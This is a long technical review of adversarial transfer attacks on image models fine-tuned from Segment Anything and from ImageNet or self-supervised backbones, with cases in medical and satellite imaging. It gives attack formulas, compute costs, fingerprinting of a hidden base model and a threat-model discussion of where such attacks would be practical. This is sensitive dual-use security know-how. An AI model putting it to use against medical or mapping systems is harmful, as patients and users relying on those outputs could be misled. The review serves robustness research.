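The road results come from SAM-Road, which Hetang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Segment Anything Model for Road Network Graph Extraction*. SAM-Road turns satellite images into road maps made of points and connections. SAM's ViT-B encoder produces the image embedding, a small new decoder marks roads and intersections, and a second new decoder determines which points to connect.

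Hetang and colleagues fine-tuned SAM-Road's whole encoder, making it the first fully fine-tuned model in the evidence on this kind of attack. Even MI-FGSM, the simplest encoder attack, cuts SAM-Road's recall from 67.9 to 34.1 percent, so fine-tuning the whole encoder doesn't prevent transfer by itself.

However, the developers trained the encoder at one tenth of the learning rate they used for the new decoders. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, so the encoder probably stayed closer to SAM than it would have at the full rate. SAM-Road also depends heavily on what SAM learned. When Hetang and colleagues trained the same architecture from weights pre-trained only on ImageNet, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 31.8 instead of 77.2. Training a SAM encoder at a higher learning rate, or on far more data, might produce a model that resists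 these perturbations better, but results from one model with one training recipe aren't enough to tell.

The recall figure describes the road network, not individual pixels. The metric, called TOPO, picks random points on the true map, finds the matching points on the predicted map, and compares which roads are reachable from each. A few gaps in important places can therefore lower recall a lot. The fall from 67.9 to 20.0 percent means that the predicted network is badly broken, but not necessarily that 70 percent of the roads the model used to find have vanished. Qin and colleagues report only recall, so their results don't show whether the attack also makes the model predict roads that don't exist.

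SAM-Road's usual way of processing large images should make it somewhat harder to attack. It covers each 2,048 × 2,048-pixel image with a 16 × 16 grid of overlapping windows, each 512 pixels wide, and averages their predictions. A pixel near the middle falls in about 25 windows, and the perturbation has to work in most of them. Croce and Hein found that perturbations optimised for a whole image lose strength on crops. Qin and colleagues don't say whether they kept this grid or attacked each window separately, which would be easier.

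### A system that contains SAM unchanged

*Grounded SAM* (2024) describes a system that joins two existing models without further training, so it isn't fine-tuned from SAM. A user types a phrase such as "watermelon", a detector called Grounding DINO draws boxes around matching objects, and SAM turns each box into a mask. The benchmark for the attack, SegInW, has 25 small datasets, with subjects ranging from elephants to brain tumours. Its score is mean average precision, which is higher when a system finds the right objects, masks them accurately and ranks its most reliable predictions first.

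The Grounded SAM test differs from the others because the attacker has the exact weights of the segmentation half, provided that they choose the right encoder size, but doesn't attack the detector directly. Under VeSCA, precision falls from 51.3 to 28.9 percent, a relative loss of 44 percent. SAM-Road's road recall falls by 70 percent, even though its encoder, unlike Grounded SAM's, has changed from the original.

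Box prompts may explain much of this, since they were also harder to defeat than clicks in earlier attacks on SAM. A mismatch in encoder size could also contribute, because the published version of Grounded SAM uses ViT-H and Qin and colleagues don't state the size of their surrogate's encoder. Their copy of the system may also differ from the published one, which scored 48.7 percent on clean images, or 49.6 percent with HQ-SAM in place of SAM.

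Qin and colleagues infer from this test that their method can attack any AI system that includes SAM, but one system is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The result does show that systems combining SAM with other models inherit part of its weakness, even when SAM is not fine-tuned.

### Which part of VeSCA does the work

Qin and colleagues tested several ways to start the attack on the shadow model. Every version in the table then builds simplices the same way.

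| Start of the attack | Shadow error (%) |
|---|---|
| DTSI, an older set of image transformations | 5.23 |
| BSR's block shuffling and rotation | 6.01 |
| VeSCA's patch rotation | 6.26 |
| UMI-GRAT's universal starting perturbation | 10.76 |
| Domain re-adaptation | 11.52 |
| Domain re-adaptation and patch rotation (full VeSCA) | 13.23 |

Domain re-adaptation contributes most. Adding it to patch rotation raises the error by 7.0 points, while adding patch rotation to domain re-adaptation raises it by 1.7. The exact contributions are uncertain because the paper describes the version that scored 11.52 percent as using BSR's transformations in one place and plain MI-FGSM in another.

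Getting this benefit requires very few images. The team tried between 20 and 200 images from SA-1B, repeating the attack five times for each number, and the results levelled off above 40. Starting VeSCA from UMI-GRAT's initial perturbation, which required 20,000 images, gave a slightly weaker attack.

The simplices that give the method its name seem to matter less. BSR alone produces an error of 4.99 percent, and simplices that start from BSR's transformations produce 6.01 percent. Simplices that start from UMI-GRAT's universal perturbation reach 10.76 percent, below the 11.96 percent of UMI-GRAT itself. Neither comparison is exact, because the original attacks apply their techniques at different stages. The paper doesn't include the decisive test, which would be an ordinary single perturbation with domain re-adaptation and no simplices. If that attack came close to 13 percent, re-adaptation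 towards SAM's training images would explain nearly all of VeSCA's success, and the search for a region would be mostly unnecessary.

In the tests of VeSCA's settings, the shadow error rises as the attack builds more simplices, peaks at four or five, and then slowly falls. This is also hard to explain, because the attack optimises each simplex independently and the formula for a sample uses the vertices of only one. More simplices shouldn't make a typical sample much stronger, unless the code combines or selects samples in a way the paper doesn't describe.

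### The cost of each image

VeSCA does far more computation per image than its competitors. Four simplices with four vertices make 16 vertices, but the attack doesn't optimise all of them. It takes ten steps for the first vertex and gets the other three starting vertices by scrambling patches. It then optimises three new vertices in each of the four simplices:

10 + 4 × 3 × 10 = 130 steps

UMI-GRAT takes 11 steps per image, including its adaptation step, and MI-FGSM takes ten. VeSCA's later steps also take more computation, because each one averages over several sampled points. The shadow error was highest with six points per step, and the supplement indicates that the main experiments used the best values. If so, the attack evaluates SAM's gradient 10 + 120 × 6 = 730 times per image, about 66 times as often as UMI-GRAT.

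Qin and colleagues acknowledge that VeSCA takes longer overall, but they consider its time per graphics card comparable to that of other methods when four cards each work on one simplex. Splitting the work this way shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. They list 1.07 seconds per "image-iteration" for VeSCA, 0.48 for UMI-GRAT, 0.37 for MI-FGSM and 3.12 for BSR, without defining the unit. If it means one step, VeSCA needs over two minutes of computing per image and UMI-GRAT about five seconds.

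The extra computation may account for some of VeSCA's lead. More steps alone probably wouldn't have helped the other attacks much, since the shadow error levelled off once VeSCA's first vertex had taken ten steps. Averaging gradients over many nearby points might have helped them more, because it is a common way to make perturbations transfer better. A fair test would give UMI-GRAT the same number of gradient evaluations, such as by averaging over several noisy copies of the image at each step.

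These figures exclude the 700,000 or more gradient steps used to compute UMI-GRAT's starting perturbation. VeSCA's only preparation is running 40 images through the encoder. An attacker starting from scratch would have to attack roughly 1,000 images before UMI-GRAT required fewer total gradient evaluations than VeSCA. Two minutes per image is no obstacle for someone who wants to alter a few satellite images.

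### Attacks published in 2026

Later work on SAM has mostly focused on newer models, and no 2026 paper appears to compare its attack with both UMI-GRAT and VeSCA. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It cites Xia and colleagues' paper, but compares its method with Attack-SAM, DarkSAM, UAD, the region-level attack by Shen and colleagues, and an attack on SAM 2. The attack targets SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and a smaller, faster variant, all general-purpose models.

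*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) also stays within one model family, transferring a perturbation from SAM 3 to SAM 3.1 and from images to video. *DarkLLM* (2026) trains a language model to generate perturbations from written instructions, using the original SAM as one of its surrogates. The perturbations suppress SAM's masks for randomly chosen clicks and boxes, so the attack depends on the decoder, as Attack-SAM does. The evidence that VeSCA outperforms UMI-GRAT on fine-tuned models therefore still comes from the team that designed VeSCA.

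## How far does the evidence reach for medical and satellite-image models?

Researchers have tested perturbations from SAM's encoder on one medical model and one satellite-image model. SAMed, which outlines organs in CT scans, almost stopped working under the UMI-GRAT attack, and SAM-Road, which maps roads, lost most of its recall under the VeSCA attack. Developers have built many other models from SAM in both fields, but most robustness tests of these models cover other problems, such as badly placed prompts, noisy scans or perturbations from unrelated models.

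### Tested and untested models

MedSAM, SAM-Med2D and MedSAM2 are general medical segmenters that hospitals and researchers can fine-tune further. No published attack appears to fool any of them by altering an image's pixels, whether it uses SAM or another model as the surrogate. *BREPS* (2026) comes closest for MedSAM, but it searches for the most harmful box prompt without changing the image. On three medical datasets, MedSAM's mean IoU was 61.5 percent with a tight box around the object and 52.4 percent with the worst box. *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) uses MedSAM2 as a baseline, but studies careless clicks and boxes rather than hostile ones.

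In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models*, Malik, Saeed and colleagues (2024) attacked the pixels of scans given to SAM-Med3D, a segmenter for whole 3D scans, but they computed the perturbations on six other medical models instead of SAM. Attacks that change pixel values directly barely affected SAM-Med3D, while VAFA, which alters a scan's frequency components, reduced its accuracy more. On abdominal CT scans, its Dice score was 72 to 73 under the pixel attacks and 65 to 67 under VAFA.

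SAM-Road seems to be the only SAM-based satellite model that anyone has attacked. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) attacked six models that compare two images of the same place and label what has changed. Their perturbations were much weaker on other models than on the surrogate. But the six models have different designs, so this result doesn't predict how well a perturbation would transfer from SAM to a model that shares its encoder.

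| Model built from SAM or named after it | What researchers have tested | Perturbation from SAM? |
|---|---|---|
| SAMed (CT) | Altered pixels | Yes |
| SAM-Road (satellite) | Altered pixels | Yes |
| SAM-Med3D (CT, MRI) | Altered pixels and frequencies | No, from other medical models |
| MedSAM | Worst-case boxes, natural corruption | No |
| SAM-Med2D | Natural corruption | No |
| MedSAM2 | Careless prompts | No |
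| Other SAM-based satellite models | No known attack | – |

### Transfer between unrelated medical models

Malik and colleagues also attacked each of the six medical models with perturbations from the other five. The SAM experiments lack a control attack from a surrogate that shares no weights with the victim, and these results partly make up for that. The scans are also comparable, since one of the datasets, BTCV, appears to be the collection that SAMed's scans come from. It has 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs.

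On BTCV, 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) with ε = 8 lowered the surrogate's own Dice score by 24 to 61 points. The other five models lost 1.3 to 4.4 points on average, depending on the surrogate, while random noise lowered scores by about 0.7 points. By comparison, MI-FGSM computed on SAM lowered SAMed's score by 41 points.

The gap suggests that ordinary transfer between medical models explains little of SAMed's loss. The comparison is rough, because SAMed segments single slices while the six models segment 3D blocks, and the attack on SAMed allowed slightly larger perturbations and used momentum. Transfer also depended on the task. On scans of head and neck tumours, the same attack lowered the other models' scores by between 4.8 and 15.9 points on average.

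VAFA transferred far better, lowering the Dice scores of unrelated models on BTCV by 32 to 48 points on average. It removes information from the scan's frequency components, so it doesn't limit the change to each pixel. An attacker targeting CT segmentation may therefore not need SAM, and avoiding models built from SAM wouldn't by itself protect a hospital.

### Natural corruption in MedFM-Robust

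Scans also degrade without an attacker when patients move, metal implants leave streaks, or low radiation doses add noise. The benchmark *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) simulates 40 kinds of damage across eight types of medical imaging. Twelve are general, such as blur and JPEG compression, and 28 are specific to one type of imaging. The benchmark defines five levels of severity by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and ranges here from 0.98 down to 0.50.

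Cui and colleagues fine-tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D in several ways to outline skin lesions, bowel polyps, brain tumours in MRI scans, and two structures in photographs of the eye. They didn't include CT scans. The segmentation tests used 19 of the 40 kinds of damage. Models tuned with LoRA lost an average of 0.048 IoU (on a scale from 0 to 1), nearly twice the 0.025 that fully fine-tuned models lost.

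Most of that difference comes from SAM-Med2D. Under the general kinds of damage, its LoRA version lost 0.051 on average and its fully fine-tuned version lost 0.019. MedSAM lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning, and its LoRA version lost less on three of the five tasks. The LoRA models were also less accurate on clean images. On polyps, for example, SAM-Med2D had an IoU of 0.628 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning. Some of the LoRA models' fragility may therefore come from not having learned their task well.

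These results don't show which kind of fine-tuning resists attacks better, because natural damage isn't chosen to exploit a model's weaknesses the way an attack is. In the BTCV tests, noise lowered the six models' Dice scores by an average of 0.7 points, and a white-box attack that was hard to see lowered them by 41.

Transfer also depends on how closely the victim's gradient matches the surrogate's, which tests with blur and noise don't measure. LoRA leaves the original weights in place, so it might make a model more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does to perturbations made using SAM. But that would be a separate weakness from the one Cui and colleagues measured. In addition, they applied LoRA to MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, which medical training had already changed from the original SAM.

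MedSAM's weights are public, like SAM's, so an attacker could use MedSAM as the surrogate against a hospital model fine-tuned from it. MedSAM would probably be closer than SAM to the hospital's model in both weights and training images. There appears to be no published test of such an attack.

### Representational drift in MedSAM

In *When Adaptation Hurts* (August 2026), Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues examined what fine-tuning does inside MedSAM. They adapted it to photographs of skin lesions in six ways and tested the adapted models on similar photographs and on two very different kinds of image, breast ultrasound and mammograms. They also varied the accuracy of the box prompts.

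Every fine-tuning method made MedSAM perform worse on the ultrasound images and mammograms. Applying LoRA to both the encoder and the decoder lowered the Dice score by 0.176 on average, while applying it to the encoder alone lowered the score by 0.043 and full fine-tuning lowered it by 0.018. Where developers apply LoRA may therefore matter more than whether they use it at all.

Haralovic and colleagues then compared each model's features with those of the original MedSAM using centred kernel alignment, which is high when two models' features show the same similarities and differences among a set of images. On the unfamiliar images, models whose decoders had stayed similar to the original tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For the encoder, the correlation was only 0.09. They caution that their data points share images and models, so the usual significance tests don't strictly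 apply. *RobustMedSAM* (2026), which adapts SAM to degraded medical images, also links robustness against corruption mainly to the decoder, according to its summary.

The encoder may still matter for adversarial transfer, because a decoder that works well on mammograms may fail on an embedding that an attack has corrupted. The study also compares features only on clean images, and similar features don't guarantee similar gradients. Its baseline is MedSAM, so it doesn't show how far any of the models have drifted from SAM.

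The study's models would still be useful for testing attacks because they share a starting point, training images and a task, but differ in how much of the network changed and where. Running the same SAM perturbations on all six versions would give the comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning that attack research lacks. That comparison would not fully isolate the fine-tuning method, because the team fully fine-tuned MedSAM at a tenth of the learning rate it used for the other methods, which may have kept that version closer to the original.

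### What happens to a CT scan before the model sees it

Xia and colleagues' attack adds the perturbation directly to the model's input. In practice, software processes a scan before the model receives it, and each step can weaken a perturbation added earlier. Shen and colleagues list image quality and preprocessing among the factors that may change the real-world effect of their attack on SAM. No one seems to have measured how well perturbations from SAM survive the usual preprocessing steps for medical scans, so the effect of those steps has to be estimated from how they work.

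CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units, from about −1,000 for air through 0 for water to more than 1,000 for dense bone. Windowing selects a narrow part of this range, for example −125 to 275 for abdominal organs, and maps it to grey values from 0 to 255. One grey level in this example equals about 1.6 Hounsfield units, so ε = 10 corresponds to a change of about 16 units in the original scan. That change shrinks to 5 grey levels if the model's window is twice as wide as the attacker expected, and grows to 20 if it is half as wide. Areas well outside the window, such as gas in the bowel, become plain black or white, and the perturbation disappears there.

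Conversion to 8 bits hardly matters, because rounding each grey value to the nearest whole number changes it by at most half a level. If an attacker starts from an 8-bit image and takes ten steps of size 2, the values are already whole numbers and rounding doesn't change them.

The lack of colour in a CT scan is a bigger obstacle. SAM expects three colour channels, so developers usually copy the scan into all three. An attack on SAM's input can change each copy differently, but a CT file holds only one value per pixel. An attacker who has to save the altered scan as a CT file must therefore make the same change in all three channels, and can adjust only a third as many values. Published results overstate the danger to stored scans if the attacks changed the channels separately.

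Resizing averages neighbouring pixels, so halving an image's width and height makes each new pixel the average of four old ones. If an attack shifts each of those four by 10 levels, up or down at random, their average typically shifts by only 5, while a perturbation that varies slowly across the image remains almost intact. JPEG compression also removes fine patterns more than broad ones. Malik and colleagues traced VAFA's damage to low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the scan, so VAFA would probably survive resizing and compression better than a pixel attack.

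A model such as SAMed processes a scan slice by slice, so the attacker has to alter every slice. The scans in SAMed's dataset have 85 to 198 slices, according to Zhu and colleagues, so attacking a whole scan at UMI-GRAT's speed of 0.36 seconds per image would take 31 to 71 seconds. If the hospital's software later changes the spacing between slices, it blends neighbouring slices, and the perturbations that the attacker computed separately for each slice will partly cancel out.

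### What happens to a satellite image

Satellite images are prepared differently. Radiometric correction converts the sensor's raw counts into reflectance, usually with a scale factor and an offset, and software then stretches the result to 8 bits. These steps change a perturbation's strength but keep its pattern. For example, if an attacker expects the software to map counts from 0 to 3,000 onto grey values from 0 to 255, a change of 10 grey levels requires about 118 counts. If the software actually maps 0 to 6,000, the change shrinks to 5 levels. Changes of only 1 or 2 levels were enough to damage SAM itself, but the main results for SAMed and SAM-Road are at ε = 10, so it is unclear how much an attack on them could be weakened and still work.

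Correcting for terrain and camera angle damages the perturbation more, because it moves and blends pixels. Cutting a large image into tiles can also disrupt an attack, because the borders of the encoder's patches shift if the tiles start somewhere the attacker didn't expect. Overlapping windows like SAM-Road's make the attack harder still.

Many satellites also record infrared light and other bands that SAM doesn't accept as input. To use them, a developer has to change the encoder's first layer or add a second encoder. An attacker can't use the public SAM to compute gradients for the extra bands, so those bands reach the model unaltered unless the attacker changes them by guesswork. A model that finds vegetation or water mainly from infrared might therefore resist the attack. SAM-Road uses ordinary colour images, so it can't be used to test this.

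### Who could alter the image

In a hospital, a scan travels from the scanner to an archive and then to the segmentation software, sometimes through an outside company. An attacker could alter it at any of these points, but would need an insider's access or a break-in. Someone with that access could also delete the scan, swap it with another patient's or change the report, so a faint perturbation is useful mainly if the attacker wants the scan to look unaltered to doctors. Services that accept pictures from the public are easier to attack, because a person who uploads a photograph of their own skin to a diagnostic app, or sends images with an insurance claim, can alter the images before submitting them.

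Satellite operators usually deliver images straight to their customers, but many users get them from resellers, public mirrors or map servers, any of which could alter the images. Drone operators control their own images completely. A landowner who has to submit drone photographs as proof of what is growing on a site would have both the access and a motive to alter them.

Monitoring systems that compare images from two dates may be vulnerable even if the attacker can access only one of the images. Yu and colleagues found that perturbing one image can also corrupt the model's labels for the other. They describe earlier research in which physical patches fooled models that detect changes in buildings. Physical patches don't require access to the image file, but they are a different method from the faint pixel patterns computed with SAM, which can't be physically applied across a landscape.

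With a universal perturbation, an attacker could add the same pattern to every image instead of computing a new one for each. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) made such perturbations from public pretrained classifiers, without any information about the satellite task. Their strongest version lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned satellite-image classifiers by 48 percent on one dataset and 60 percent on another. The attacker still has to add the pattern before the model receives the image, but compromised software could do this automatically.

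### What a wrong mask would do

The damage from an attack depends on whether a person checks the mask. SAMed marked almost nothing correctly under the UMI-GRAT attack. A radiologist who saw no liver outline on the scan would know that the software had failed. The hospital would lose time and perhaps stop trusting the tool, but the patient would probably be safe.

A plausible mistake, such as a tumour outline that is a few millimetres too small, would be more dangerous than an obviously wrong mask. The attacks on SAMed and SAM-Road don't control what the victim model draws instead of the correct mask. To produce a particular wrong outline, an attacker would have to predict how the victim's private decoder responds, which they can't learn from the public SAM. So far, there is much better evidence that an attacker can ruin a mask than that they can replace it with a plausible wrong one.

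The perturbation might also be visible enough to reveal the attack. *When Background Matters* (2026), which attacks medical models that answer questions about images, reports that existing transferable attacks leave distortions in greyscale scans that clinicians can easily see. That claim is about other attacks, and no study seems to have asked radiologists whether they notice perturbations from SAM at ε = 10.

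Human review is less likely to catch errors when the mask is only an intermediate step. Zhu and colleagues note that medical software passes masks on to later tasks such as classification, measurement and scan alignment. A doctor may then see only a liver volume or a tumour's growth since the last visit. Satellite systems process areas too large for anyone to check completely. Yu and colleagues point out that missed changes can hide important events and false ones can raise unnecessary alarms. A missing road is also harder to notice than a missing liver, because the reviewer doesn't know in advance that the road should be there.

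### Is the threat practical?

The main reason to take the threat seriously is that an attacker needs so little. SAM's weights are free, an attack on a whole CT scan takes about a minute, and even an older method such as MI-FGSM halved SAMed's Dice score. SAM-Road also failed under attack, even though its developers had retrained the entire encoder. Because SAMed and SAM-Road come from such different fields, they are probably not the only vulnerable models.

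However, both results come from laboratory tests on research models, and it isn't clear how many SAM-based models are in routine use. Cui and colleagues say that medical foundation models are widely deployed in clinical settings but give no examples. Zhu and colleagues list obstacles to using segmentation models in practice, including data that differ between institutions and poor integration with diagnostic procedures. A real attacker would also have to guess which model the target was fine-tuned from and how it preprocesses images, usually without seeing its output.

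An attacker would have to break in before altering hospital scans, and someone with that access would be more likely to tamper in other ways. A ruined mask is also easy to spot if someone looks at it. The attack is most practical where strangers supply the images and software acts on the masks without review, as in automated claims processing or large-scale mapping from submitted drone photographs. No one has yet published a test of a SAM-based system of that kind.

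## How does this compare with attacking models built on ImageNet backbones?

Before SAM, developers usually saved time and data by starting from a public backbone, a network that had already learned, usually from ImageNet, to extract useful features from images. They replaced the last layer, trained the result on their own images, and often left the other weights unchanged. Attackers could download the same backbone, and researchers showed in 2018 that this was enough to fool models whose weights they had never seen. Encoder attacks on SAM use the same approach.

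### Copying another image's features

The first extensive study came from Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. They call the public model the teacher and the model built from it the student. The attacker picks a source image x to alter and a target image xₜ from the class that the student should wrongly report. The attack then looks for an altered image x′:

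minimise ‖T(x′) − T(xₜ)‖₂ subject to d(x′, x) < P

T is the output of the teacher's first K layers, and d measures how different the altered image looks from the original. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so if the student kept the first K layers unchanged and the match is perfect, the student must give the two matched images the same label, whatever its remaining layers do. In practice, the limit P prevents a perfect match.

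The team attacked four student models. The teacher model for faces was VGG-Face, trained on photographs of people, and the other teachers were trained on ImageNet.

| Student's task | Layers left frozen | Target class reported (%) | Any wrong class reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1 | 37.3 |

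The attack was less effective against students with more retrained layers, but the students also differed in their tasks and perturbation limits. The iris model was so sensitive to noise that its 100 percent result is weak evidence of transfer.

Full fine-tuning didn't always protect models from the attack. Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial to build classifiers that distinguish ants from bees. The attack succeeded 88.0 percent of the time when only the last layer had been retrained and 87.4 percent after full fine-tuning. They suggest that short training at a low learning rate had barely changed the weights. The attacker's task was also easier, since with two classes any error produces the target class. SAM-Road's developers also retrained its encoder at a low learning rate, which may help explain why perturbations from SAM still work on SAM-Road.

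The team also tried fooling the teacher in the usual way, by making it predict the wrong ImageNet class, but fewer than 0.3 percent of those images fooled the students. The attack had to target the teacher's features instead. Similarly, attacks on SAM's embeddings transfer better to downstream models than attacks on its masks.

### Identifying the teacher

An attacker who doesn't know the teacher can sometimes identify it by sending the student a few specially made images. If the developer retrained only the last layer, the student's class scores are:

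S(x) = W · T(x) + b

Here T(x) is the teacher's feature vector, and W and b are the new layer's weights and constant offsets. For each candidate teacher, the attacker makes a fingerprint image whose features are all close to zero. If the student was built on that teacher, the first term almost disappears and the student returns little more than the offsets, which are nearly equal for all classes. Otherwise, the features aren't close to zero and the scores vary widely across classes.

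Wang and colleagues measured this variation with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all values are equal. They tested seven students with ten fingerprint images for each of seven candidate teachers. The coefficient was below 0.06 for every correct candidate and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The method even distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that differed only in their weights. Checking seven candidates takes 70 queries, far fewer than most attacks that rely on queries alone need.

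The method stops working when the developer retrains more than the last layer. For the traffic-sign and flower students, the coefficient stayed above 0.83 with every fingerprint. The attacker then knows only that either the teacher isn't on the list or the developer retrained more than the last layer.

There were often few candidate teacher models. Google Cloud ML's tutorial used InceptionV3 by default, and PyTorch offered six teachers for image classification. The team built a flower classifier from Google's tutorial, identified its teacher, and fooled the classifier in 96.5 percent of attempts.

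### Attacks that need less information

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) removed the need for a picture from the target class. The attack creates an image that makes one of the teacher's features very large and keeps the others near zero. The student's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight for each class, so the student predicts with near-certainty whichever class has the largest weight for that feature. The attacker doesn't know which class that will be, but can repeat the process with other features.

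Student models that recognised five people matched 87.8 percent of the attack images to someone with over 99 percent confidence, compared with 12.6 percent of ordinary photographs of strangers. ZOO, an attack that relies only on queries, reached 76.1 percent after about a million of them. The attack images succeeded less often as developers retrained more layers, but Rezaei and Liu still considered the attack effective.

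This attack has no perturbation budget, so it suits an unattended face login better than a scan that a doctor will look at. It is also easy to detect, because it pushes a feature value toward 1,000, while the largest value the team saw in natural faces was about 47. When they limited the feature value to 50, the attack almost never worked.

Two 2020 papers continued in this direction. *Headless Horseman* describes attacks that require no knowledge of the student's dataset or labels. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* proposes that each output of a fine-tuned model is roughly a weighted sum of the original model's outputs, which would explain why perturbations carry over.

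### Universal perturbations from pre-trained encoders

Later attacks mostly targeted encoders trained on unlabeled images by self-supervised learning. Like SAM's encoder, these output features but no classes, so the attacker has no labels to work with.

Ban and Dong introduced pre-trained adversarial perturbations (PAP) in 2022. The attacker uses images from the encoder's original training set to compute a universal perturbation that makes the features in the encoder's early layers as large as possible.

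*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) dropped the requirement for the original training images. Its attack, AdvEncoder, trains a small network to produce either a faint universal perturbation or a visible patch. The training loss pushes the features of perturbed images away from those of clean images, changes the fine detail that carries texture, and keeps the perturbation small. DarkSAM later used the same idea about texture against SAM.

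AdvEncoder's success depended heavily on the encoder and the downstream data. In tests on encoders from 14 training methods, the attacker used images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The universal perturbation fooled the downstream classifier on 57 to 94 percent of images when the classifier also used CIFAR-10, and on 30 to 72 percent when it used STL10, another set of ten classes.

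### The Downstream Transfer Attack

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, August 2024) computes a separate perturbation for each image. Its attacker knows almost exactly what an attacker using SAM knows. The paper was published two months before Xia and colleagues presented UMI-GRAT.

The attack (DTA) works on the vectors that a vision transformer keeps for the patches of an image, usually called tokens. It minimises their average cosine similarity before and after the perturbation:

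Lₖ = (1/n) · Σₜ cos( fₖ(x)ₜ , fₖ(x′)ₜ )

Here fₖ(x)ₜ is token t after layer k, and n is the number of tokens. The attack first runs three steps on layer 1. It stops if the average similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks all layers from a third of the way through the encoder to the end, picks the four with the lowest similarity, and starts again on those four.

The most vulnerable layers depended on how the encoder was trained. They were layers 1 to 3 of 12 for MAE, a method that trains an encoder to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and layers 7 to 9 for DINO, another self-supervised method. This explains why PAP, which attacks only early layers, fooled fully fine-tuned models built from MAE on 94.7 percent of images, but those built from DINO on only 23.0 percent.

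Zheng and colleagues tested three encoders, ten downstream datasets and three kinds of fine-tuning, with ε = 10. NRDM in the table is an older attack that distorts the features in one fixed layer.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) | Adapters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |
| NRDM | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
| DTA | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |

These are the shares of images that the victim misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the attack. Every attack did better against LoRA and adapters than against full fine-tuning. The gap is only about 2 points for DTA, but DTA has little room to improve. Random guessing on a ten-class dataset is wrong 90 percent of the time, so many of these models had already lost all useful accuracy. PAP has more room to improve, and its gaps are 12 to 16 points.

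This comparison, which is still missing for SAM, suggests that full fine-tuning helps a little but can't be relied on. It also measures the effect of attacks directly, unlike the tests of medical models, which used natural corruption.

DTA also worked on tasks other than classification. On a semantic segmenter built from an MAE encoder, it lowered mean IoU on ADE20K from 48.1 to 15.5 percent, a relative loss of 68 percent. SAM-Road lost 70 percent of its recall under VeSCA, although recall and mean IoU measure different things. The DTA result shows that attacks could make segmenters built from an ImageNet encoder fail badly before anyone had attacked a model fine-tuned from SAM.

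### What the attacker needs to know

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much each piece of information about the victim helps. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones, all but one of them pre-trained on ImageNet. For each backbone, they varied three things:

- the downstream dataset, out of four
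- the tuning mode, meaning whether training changed all the weights or only the new layers
- the tuning depth, meaning whether they added one new layer or three

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 models per backbone. Each model served as the victim, with the other 15 from the same backbone as surrogates. That makes 16 × 15 = 240 pairs per backbone and 5,040 across all 21 backbones, so the team's total of about 20,000 comparisons probably includes several attacks on each pair.

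They then compared attacks from surrogates that matched the victim in only some respects. Not knowing the tuning mode weakened the attacks most, followed by not knowing the dataset. The number of new layers mattered least. When the victim's developer had trained only the new layers, attacks from surrogates were almost as successful as white-box attacks. Full fine-tuning made these attacks much weaker, and matching the victim's other details then hardly helped.

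### Attacking the backbone directly

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a simpler method that needs no surrogate classifier. Their backbone attack maximises this loss:

L = 1 − cos( B(x), B(x′) )

B(x) is the backbone's feature vector for the clean image, and B(x′) is the one for the perturbed image. The attack works much like Croce and Hein's encoder attack on SAM. The main difference is that theirs measures change by squared distance, while the backbone attack maximizes a cosine loss, which depends only on the feature vector's direction. If the features move from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the squared distance is 2, but the cosine loss stays at 0. If they move from (1, 1) to (1, −1) instead, the cosine loss rises to 1.

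Attacking the backbone directly worked better than using almost any surrogate, and was often nearly as successful as a white-box attack, regardless of the victim's dataset, tuning mode or number of new layers. An attacker who has the backbone but knows little else is therefore better off attacking it than guessing how the developer trained the victim. The attacks on SAM's downstream models also target the backbone and ignore the decoder.

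The backbone attack helps reconcile these results with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found only a small benefit from full fine-tuning. The sharp drop Arakelyan and colleagues report is for attacks computed on other fine-tuned classifiers. DTA and the backbone attack both target the public encoder's features, and both remained strong after full fine-tuning.

### How much are the backbone's weights worth?

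Arakelyan and colleagues concluded that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about the victim. To test this, they trained two sets of models from one ResNet-50 backbone, using the same datasets, tuning modes and numbers of layers but different batch sizes (the number of images per training step), so the final weights differed. They then used models from one set to attack their counterparts in the other, which simulated an attacker who knows everything except the victim's weights. The backbone attack did at least as well on average.

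The experiment shows only that knowing the training details adds little once an attacker has the backbone, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. Both sets started from the same backbone, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the weights was using a surrogate trained from them. Testing how useful the training details are without the backbone would require surrogates trained in the same way from a different one.

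The comparison with black-box attacks is also weaker than it sounds. Arakelyan and colleagues report that the backbone attack clearly beats Square, a strong query attack, but they allowed Square only ten queries per image. They say such attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000. The backbone attack might not win if Square were allowed a typical number of queries.

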